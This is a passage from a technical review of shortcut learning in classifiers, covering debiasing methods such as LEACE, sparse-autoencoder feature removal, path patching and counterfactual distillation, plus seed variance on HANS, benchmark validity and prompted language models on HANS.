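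It can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the highest overlap compression used γ = 1. An overconfident bias model also gives conflicting examples too much weight, so it may have caused a similar reversal there. PoE can have the same problem. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with two artificial tokens, the main model learned to cancel the bias model's prediction, which required representing the token that the bias model used.

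### Does a hidden shortcut come back?

The most direct evidence that the shortcut is only hidden comes from Igbaria and Belinkov. When they refit the classification layer of debiased models on ordinary MNLI, the models lost much of their gain on HANS.

Other studies show that networks can keep old features through later training. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can still rely on a spurious attribute after ordinary fine-tuning on a new dataset. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes abilities that seemed to disappear during fine-tuning on synthetic tasks but returned with further training, even at a small learning rate. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023), networks learned two image tasks in sequence. The stronger the colour shortcut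 in the first task, the more the networks separated colour from greyscale images after learning the second. None of these studies measures how long a debiased classifier stays debiased, but their results make it plausible that an unused feature survives and becomes useful again.

DFR's success on Waterbirds is compatible with Igbaria and Belinkov's contrasting result because the refitting data differ. Igbaria and Belinkov used data in which overlap still predicts entailment, so using overlap helped the new layer fit the data. DFR uses group-balanced data, in which the background does not predict the bird's class. A hidden shortcut is therefore mainly a risk if someone retrains the model on biased data.

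Even then, removing the shortcut beforehand may not help much, because the new data can teach it again. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found that, on a dataset of Wikipedia comments, changing the pretrained model had little effect on social bias after fine-tuning. Mendelson and Belinkov don't think an extractable shortcut is necessarily bad. A representation that marks negation clearly may help a model understand negated sentences.

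### Linear erasure

Researchers can also delete the shortcut from a representation the model has already learned, instead of changing the loss. *LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which guarantees that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept better than a constant guess. This property, called *linear guardedness*, holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. That condition is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation $X$ and the concept $Z$.

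Among all linear edits with this property, LEACE makes the one that changes the representation least:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes those directions. A concept with two values has only one such direction.

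A small example shows both what this removes and what it leaves. Suppose a network represents sentence pairs with two numbers, one for overlap and one for entailment. Overlap gives the right label in six of eight pairs:

| Pairs | Before (overlap, entailment) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 entailed, high overlap | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| 1 non-entailed, high overlap | (1, −1) | (0, −1.5) |
| 1 entailed, low overlap | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
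| 3 non-entailed, low overlap | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.5) |

Both overlap groups now average zero, so a linear probe for overlap learns nothing. The sign of the second number still gives the right label on every pair. But the number's exact value also reveals the overlap, since 0.5 and −1.5 occur only with high overlap. A nonlinear probe could therefore recover the shortcut perfectly, and so could a linear probe restricted to entailed pairs.

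He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this second leak is unavoidable. If the task label and the concept correlate, a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task cannot block linear prediction of the concept both overall and within each label. They applied LEACE to the outputs of four pretrained image networks for 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On new images, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 across the four networks, and small nonlinear networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

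They also studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the chest tube used to treat it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and made them harder to detect in images with a tube than in those without one. A version that equalises averages only within each diagnosis kept the AUROC at 0.865. Nonlinear probes could still detect the tube after either version, scoring about 0.77 within diagnoses.

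The original *LEACE* experiments show that refitting a linear classifier can also make it biased again. The classifier predicted people's professions from BERT representations of their biographies, and gender was the concept to erase. Erasure reduced the gap between the shares of men and women correctly identified from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158. After erasure, a linear classifier could not predict gender overall, but other features that differ between men and women within a profession could still affect the predictions.

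Erasure can also test whether a network uses information that a probe can find. *LEACE* describes an experiment that removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. Removal changed the model's word predictions only mildly until layer 8 and affected accuracy most at layer 11, although previous work had found that probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. Probes are therefore a poor guide to which information in a layer the later layers depend on.

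### Removing features with sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated features, so switching it off to remove a shortcut can also hurt performance on the task. A *sparse autoencoder* is designed to separate these features. It encodes the network's representation in a larger set of units, then reconstructs the original from them. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the units' activity, so that only a few units are active on any input.

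In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the second-to-last layer of image classifiers. They correlated each unit's activity with the presence of the shortcut in a small labelled set, then zeroed the 1% of units with the highest correlations. The unchanged last layer then classified the reconstructed representation. They tested the method on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a set of skin images in which coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases and 0.5% of the malignant ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and 200 labelled images per group.

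| Dataset and network | Standard | DFR, 25 | Autoencoder, 25 | DFR, 200 | Autoencoder, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

The method did best with few labels and with ResNet-50, the more modern network. Choosing which units to silence seems to take less data than fitting a new layer. With AlexNet on Waterbirds, the method did worse than DFR at both label-set sizes, and group subsampling reached 72.1% with 200 labels.

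It's less clear how selective the removal is. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, accuracy stayed high until Ahsan and colleagues had silenced more than 70% of the units, so most units contributed little that the classifier needed. The experiments also measured accuracy, not whether a probe could still find the background. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the removal. Suppressing a single selected feature throughout an image lowered the correct class's pre-softmax score by only 0.098 on average, because the evidence was spread over many features and locations.

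*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests selectivity more directly. A classifier learns to predict profession from an autoencoder's units, using data where profession correlates with gender. Researchers then silence the units that encode gender and measure accuracy on balanced data. The score is high only if the autoencoder encodes gender and profession in different units.

### Tracing a shortcut through a text classifier

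Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, examined how a shortcut reaches the prediction. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Only 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews contained an inserted name, but adding the "negative" actor's name to positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and adding the "positive" actor's name to negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%.

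They used *path patching* to find the parts of the model responsible for the shortcut. They ran the model on a review containing the shortcut, an actor's name, and on the same review with a random name of the same length. They then copied one component's activations from the second run into the first and measured how much the prediction changed. A few attention heads in the last two layers, mainly one in the final layer, had the largest effect. Attention heads move information between words, and these focused on the actor's name and pushed the prediction towards a label. The heads depended on earlier layers that process each word separately, especially the first. Those layers seem to retrieve what the model has learned about the name.

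To check this account, Eshuijs and colleagues copied only these components' activations from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the accuracy drop on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones, so the path explains much but not all of the shortcut's effect.

Switching off the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. The early layers stayed the same, so the model could presumably still recognise the actor but had lost its main way of using the name to predict the label. This is good evidence that hiding a shortcut can be enough if the model isn't trained further. However, the "positive" actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points, and the study covers one artificial shortcut in one small model. Nobody retrained the model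 afterwards to see whether other heads would take over.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, make a similar cut in the weights instead of the attention heads. They decompose the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix and discard its smaller components. On CivilComments, this reduced the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They call the evidence preliminary, but it also suggests that a shortcut can be separated from most of what a model learns in fine-tuning.

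### Measuring how fast the shortcut returns

To decide whether hidden shortcuts matter, researchers would have to measure, in the same models, how easily a shortcut can be extracted, how much the model uses it and whether the model relearns it later. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) provides a suitable design. It debiases a model on half of a dataset, then fine-tunes it without debiasing on the other half, or on a different dataset or task.

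For MNLI, the experiment should compare models that have the same accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS but differ in overlap compression. Researchers would erase overlap information from each model to see whether its predictions change, then fine-tune copies on ordinary data, balanced data and a related task. They would retest the copies on HANS after every few hundred examples.

The experiment also needs a control model that never learned the shortcut. Any network may learn the shortcut from ordinary MNLI, so researchers could use an artificial token as the shortcut instead, and train one model with the token and another without it. If the models with higher compression relearned the shortcut faster than the other models and the control, removing it from the representation would have a practical benefit. If all the models, including the control, relearned it at the same rate, developers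 would do better to repair the data they use for later training.

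## Do gains on one challenge set carry over to others?

Most of the gains described so far come from one challenge set built around one shortcut. A method that makes a classifier better at its task should also help on other challenge sets, but the evidence for this is mixed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found small gains on 10 of 12 other datasets after tuning on each one. In *UNMASK*'s experiments, product of experts (PoE) outperformed deep feature reweighting (DFR) on HANS but did worse on CivilComments. Establishing that a gain on HANS is real is also harder than most papers suggest.

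### How much scores vary between training runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. On MNLI's development set, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the non-entailed half of HANS, they differed far more:

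| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| Lexical overlap, prepositional phrase after the subject | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| Lexical overlap, passive | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

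The non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so the gap between the worst and best run on these pairs changes the overall score by more than eight points. PoE and confidence regularization gained about that much in Utama and colleagues' comparison. A standard deviation of 12 points on these pairs adds about two points of noise to the overall score of a single run. If two papers test equally good methods and each averages three runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is at least as large as many reported differences between debiasing methods.

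Some variation between runs comes only from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the runs that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was 0.21 points. For the larger version of BERT, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

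BERT's runs on HANS also vary more than the choice of test pairs can explain. With 5,000 pairs in each category, that choice would produce a standard deviation of less than one point, but the observed one is 12. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that handle lexical overlap well and the runs that fail lie in separate basins, meaning regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that MNLI has many solutions, none of which training favors over the others, so the starting weights and the order of the data determine which one a run reaches. They expect that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation.

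Debiasing could help by making good solutions more common, but it doesn't necessarily make runs more consistent. Sanh and colleagues' debiased models varied widely.

### Gains from predicting "non-entailment" more often

Debiasing trains a classifier to treat high word overlap as weak evidence for entailment. The classifier may learn more about sentence structure as a result, or it may only raise its threshold for predicting entailment on high-overlap pairs, without getting better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment among them.

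The effect of a stricter threshold can be large. On average, the 100 BERT runs got 98% of the entailed half of HANS right and 15% of the non-entailed half, or 57% overall. Suppose a network gives each pair a score for entailment and predicts entailment when the score passes a threshold. If the scores in both halves follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

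$$d = \Phi^{-1}(a_E) + \Phi^{-1}(a_N)$$

where $a_E$ and $a_N$ are the accuracies on the entailed and non-entailed halves and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For these runs, $d$ is about 1.0. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would give about 70% on each half. The overall score would rise by 13 points, although the network would rank the pairs exactly as before.

The average of the two halves is therefore only a partial check, and both accuracies are needed to see what changed. The average stays at 50% for a classifier that can't tell the halves apart, but if the classifier already could to a weak degree, a better threshold alone can raise it. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, standard training got 98% and 26% on the two halves, and PoE got 65% and 71%. The overall score rose by more than five points, but $d$ fell from about 1.4 to 0.9. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues'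 experiments, PoE got 96% and 37%, which leaves $d$ at about 1.4. These estimates are rough because they pool three heuristics and small errors in an accuracy near 100% change $d$ noticeably. They still suggest that much of PoE's gain on HANS could come from a better threshold.

The 100 BERT runs, by contrast, differed in $d$. No run scored below 93% on entailed lexical-overlap pairs, so the run that got 55% of the non-entailed ones right must have had a $d$ of at least 1.6. The run that got 5% of them right had a $d$ of at most 0.4.

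To test for a threshold effect, researchers could raise the standard model's threshold for predicting entailment until that model matched the debiased model on the entailed half, then compare the two on the non-entailed half. If the debiased model did no better there, its gain would carry over only to data where high-overlap pairs are often non-entailed. On data like MNLI, where most such pairs are entailed, a higher threshold would reduce accuracy.

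### Do image benchmarks agree on the best method?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined whether the datasets used to compare debiasing methods rank those methods in the same order. It began with published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods from SubpopBench, a library that runs many methods under the same conditions.

Methods often ranked differently on different datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a dataset of objects, plants and animals in contexts such as grass, water or dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The standard deviation across methods was about six points on both datasets, so the differences in ranking can't be explained by scores being close together.

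Even on Waterbirds alone, the top method differs between sets of results. DFR has the highest published score, but LISA, a method that trains on blends of examples, scored highest in Bell and colleagues' own runs, at 87.0%. They followed SubpopBench's procedure, which tries 16 random settings per method and then trains the method with its best setting using three seeds.

They propose three tests for a benchmark:

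- *ERM failure*: standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

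The last test requires a measure of how similar two problems are, and for this they introduce a statistic called K:

$$K = \log \frac{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained the standard way, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. K is high when discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. The published values look like per-example averages. If so, Waterbirds' K of 1.32 means the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the standard one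 does.

K is meant to capture how often the shortcut matches the label, how easy the shortcut is to learn and how hard the task is. Bell and colleagues tested this by altering Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the bird, and it fell when they added noise to the background. Mutual information, a common measure of a shortcut's strength, depends only on how often labels and backgrounds occur together, so noise doesn't affect it. Bell and colleagues also built Citybirds, which replaces the land and water backgrounds with rural and urban ones, and got the same K as for Waterbirds. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave almost the same K values (a correlation of 0.97 across datasets).

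To test convergent validity, the paper plots each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K. Agreement should fall as the difference grows, and the last numerical column below shows how steeply it falls. "Animals vs. plants" is a control created for the paper from photographs of Asia and Europe, in which the network can hardly recognise the continent.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Best method |
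|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | Reweighting |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Class-balanced loss |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Group DRO |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Resampling |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT |
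| Animals vs. plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | Group DRO |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | Group DRO |

ImageNetBG, a nine-class version of ImageNet meant to measure reliance on backgrounds, fails all three tests. This verdict is convincing because standard training does about equally well on all its groups, which leaves little for a debiasing method to correct.

The verdict on MNLI is less certain. MNLI passes the first two tests and separates the methods better than Waterbirds does, but it fails on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues warn that K depends on the network and that BERT's values aren't comparable with the image network's. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the set, and one comparison isn't enough to fit a slope. MNLI's low score may therefore mean only that methods rank differently on it than on image datasets. However, its negative K is consistent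 with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that equal group weights don't help on MNLI, although Group DRO gained more than 11 points there.

Four methods combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation across benchmarks: reweighting, resampling, Group DRO and CRT, which retrains the classifier on rebalanced data. All four are simple and had access to group labels throughout. The result supports Idrissi and colleagues' argument that balancing the data is a strong baseline, but it offers little evidence about methods for unknown shortcuts.

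For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest computing K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new, and compared it with two alternatives: always using Group DRO, which had the highest average over all benchmarks, and always using resampling, which had the highest average over the valid ones. Choosing by K matched or beat both alternatives on five datasets, but most of the gains were around a point or less, and on MetaShift it did almost eight points worse than resampling. Worst-group accuracy averaged over the eight datasets was 71.8% for choosing by K, 71.5% for Group DRO and 72.3% for resampling. K helps explain why benchmarks disagree, but there is little evidence yet that using it leads to better choices of method.

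### Scarce data and very strong shortcuts

The usual benchmarks also have enough bias-conflicting examples to train and tune on, which real problems may lack. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared five methods when such examples are scarce. Four of their five tasks have only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the shortcut is right 98% of the time in at least one class. Each rare group has eight training and two validation images.

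The first four tasks, with their shortcuts in parentheses, are to judge the brightness of a small square (background brightness), recognise a smile (watermark opacity), recognise blond hair (gender), and detect cancer in Camelyon17 tissue images (the colour tint of each hospital's images). Each of these has two versions, with one or two rare groups. The fifth task, Follicles, is to classify the growth stage of ovarian follicles in 1,507 microscope images, with follicle size as a natural shortcut.

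Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in the network's representation that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC projects that direction out, while RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along it. A third, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), works on the data:

1. Train an image generator on the same biased data.
2. Use it to change each image slightly until the biased network's prediction flips. These altered images are called counterfactuals.
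3. Ask a teacher whether the true class has changed as well.
4. If it hasn't, the network was responding to something irrelevant. Add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
5. Fine-tune the network on the enlarged dataset.

For example, the generator may make the watermark on an unsmiling face more opaque, after which the network predicts a smile. The teacher still labels the face as unsmiling, so the image joins the rare group of unsmiling faces with opaque watermarks. CFKD needs no group labels, and its stopping criterion is the share of counterfactuals on which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

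The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups. Every method except CFKD had correct group labels. The last two rows are averages over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, one | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, two | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
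| Smiling, one | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, two | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond hair, one | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, two | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, one | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
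| Average worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD was the most consistent method, with the best score on six of the nine datasets. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller in worst-group accuracy. On one version of Camelyon17, CFKD brought no gain on average and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR, which did best on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, had the lowest average of the five methods.

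The comparison gives CFKD an important advantage. The teacher stands in for a human expert, but in these experiments it was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of the same dataset. The other methods had no such source of unbiased judgements. Bender also appears to be CFKD's lead author, so this isn't a fully independent test.

The design also puts DFR at a disadvantage, since it normally has a pretrained network and held-out data. Here the networks started from random weights, and on every dataset except Follicles, DFR had to reuse 32 training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because it had to correct a network that had already fitted the training data. The results fairly represent what these methods can do with very little data, but they don't overturn the earlier results on larger datasets.

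Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiments with group labels inferred by SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that affected each prediction. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and never for blond hair. Automatic clustering almost always failed, so they picked out clusters by eye, knowing what the shortcut was. On the smiling task, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. On Follicles, the inferred labels lowered DFR's average accuracy from 82.7% to 76.1% and RR-ClArC's from 79.8% to 68.8%, which was below the uncorrected network's.

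Not all of these changes come from wrong labels. On one version of Squares, RR-ClArC's score rose from 79.6% to 86.8% even though the inferred labels were almost perfect. The noise in this study, which used a single starting network per dataset, could therefore be about seven points.

Much of that noise comes from tuning. With two validation images in a rare group, getting one more right raises average group accuracy by 12.5 points. If there are two such groups and a model is right on half of all rare images, it will get all four rare validation images right one time in 16. A search over 100 independent settings should therefore produce about six that get all four right by luck. Even on Follicles, which has more validation images, the setting with the best validation score for P-ClArC got 76.6% on the test set, while another way of computing the shortcut direction would have given 81.1%.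 With inferred labels on the same dataset, choosing a model by RR-ClArC's validation scores was no better than choosing at random. A method that ranks first on Waterbirds, which has a balanced validation set, may lose its advantage where it can't be tuned properly.

### Several shortcuts at once

All these benchmarks treat each dataset as if it had one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue that real images contain many cues, and they report that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. In their dataset UrbanCars, the task is to classify a car's body type, which correlates with two controlled shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car.

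Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives when this happens in a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength $s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, where ρ is the share of training examples on which it indicates the right label. The cues are independent once the label is fixed. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the real feature, such as the car itself. The classifier is right on a group exactly when

$$s_c + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

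The sums include only the shortcuts that debiasing hasn't removed. Suppose the car indicates the right label 88% of the time, the background 95% and the object 82%, which gives strengths of 2.0, 2.9 and 1.5. The table shows the left side of the formula for images where the car indicates the right label.

| Misleading cue | Nothing removed | Object removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
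| Neither | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Object | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Background | 0.6 | −0.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Both | −2.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Removing the object shortcut makes the classifier fail when the background misleads, because the object had happened to offset the background's effect. In this model, the classifier doesn't rely on the background any more than before, since its weight on the background hasn't changed. The worst group still improves, from −2.4 to −0.9, and Alavi proves that in this model removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy. Removing only the background, the stronger shortcut, is enough for the classifier to get every group right.

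Real networks show much the same pattern. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds as a second shortcut and trained networks on images with one or both shortcuts randomised. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised.

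On UrbanCars, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 20.0%, compared with 71.2% for Just Train Twice (JTT), 80.5% for Group DRO and 86.9% for DFR. JTT removed the gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points. Training on images edited to vary both shortcuts reached 94.1% when the edits used the dataset's own tools for replacing backgrounds and objects, but 72.0% when an image generator made the edits. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

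Two methods from 2025 address several shortcuts without group labels. Sebra ranks the training examples in each class by how strongly they show shortcuts, which it infers from how easily the network learns each example. A ranking can place an example with one misleading cue between those with none and those with two, whereas JTT only divides examples into those that were misclassified and the rest.

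*MiMu* (2025) presents a method for transformers and trains on natural images from ImageNet instead of UrbanCars' composites. It tests the networks on images with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. The networks relied strongly on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks, consistent with Alavi's idea that cues differ in strength. *MiMu* also assumes that accuracy with several shortcuts usually lies between the accuracies with each one alone. In Alavi's experiment, accuracy was much lower when both shortcuts were misleading than when only one was, but the set-ups differ enough that both could be correct.

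Group labels become less useful as the number of shortcuts grows. If four independent shortcuts each predict the correct label 95% of the time, all four predict the wrong label on only one image in 160,000. Alavi built such a dataset from 8,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for DFR, compared with 70.9% for a network trained with all four shortcuts randomised.

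The most direct test of whether gains carry over uses a version with eight shortcuts. Alavi randomised four of them and measured accuracy on images where only some of the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on average. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 image groups and rose in none.

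## Do larger pretrained models still need debiasing?

Most of the text experiments so far start from BERT, which dates from 2018. Later pretrained models do better on HANS without any debiasing. In *UNMASK*'s experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS with standard training, and BERT scored 52.4%. Networks rely on shortcuts because shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. Better pretraining teaches a network more about grammar and meaning, which makes the task easier, so shortcuts may lose their advantage.

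However, larger pretrained models may still need debiasing because pretraining does not change the fine-tuning data. If a cue predicts the label in those data, a network can still lower its training loss by using it, and a stronger network may learn cues that BERT would miss. On CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that the gains come from pretrained models generalising from the few bias-conflicting examples in the training data. MNLI, for example, has 261 pairs with full word overlap and no entailment. A network that already represents who did what to whom could learn from a handful of these that word order matters, while a network without that knowledge could only memorise them.

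If this is right, pretraining helps a model learn from exceptions but can't replace them, so it should help least where they are rarest. QQP has only about 200 non-duplicate pairs with identical words, and DeBERTa-V3 trained on it scored 55.7% on PAWS, below the score for always answering "non-duplicate". SimReg raised DeBERTa-V3's score by 11 points, so this stronger model still benefited from debiasing.

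### Prompted models on HANS

A language model can also classify sentence pairs from instructions in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* with a collection called Shortcut Suite. It has 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs and six altered or specially built sets. Three come from HANS, one for each heuristic, and the others target negation, position and style.

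The table gives accuracy, rounded to whole percentages, when the prompt contained only instructions. Each HANS cell gives accuracy on the entailed half, then on the non-entailed half. The BERT row repeats McCoy and colleagues' results for the fine-tuned model.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |
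| GPT-4 | 86 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76 | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57 | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 54 | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 58 | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 62 | 84 / 89 | 88 / 48 | 79 / 40 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75 | 94 / 97 | 100 / 40 | 84 / 11 |

GPT-4 averages about 90% over the six HANS subsets, far above BERT's 55%, and it made no errors on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. Gemini-Pro averages about 74%, which RoBERTa, a far smaller model, matched after ordinary fine-tuning. The models do much better on swapped subjects and objects than on sentences such as "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", where adjacent words form a false statement.

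These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to newer models, many of which reason at length before answering.

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on non-entailed constituent pairs but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on non-entailed subsequence pairs. All of GPT-4's HANS scores with reasoning are multiples of 1/150, which suggests that each score is based on about 150 pairs and could easily be off by several points.

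They also cite a gain of 40.9 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on non-entailed constituent pairs, but its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell by 42 points, from 95.9% to 53.9%. The model no longer answered "entailment" for nearly every pair, but it was no better at telling the two kinds apart.

### Do larger models rely on shortcuts more?

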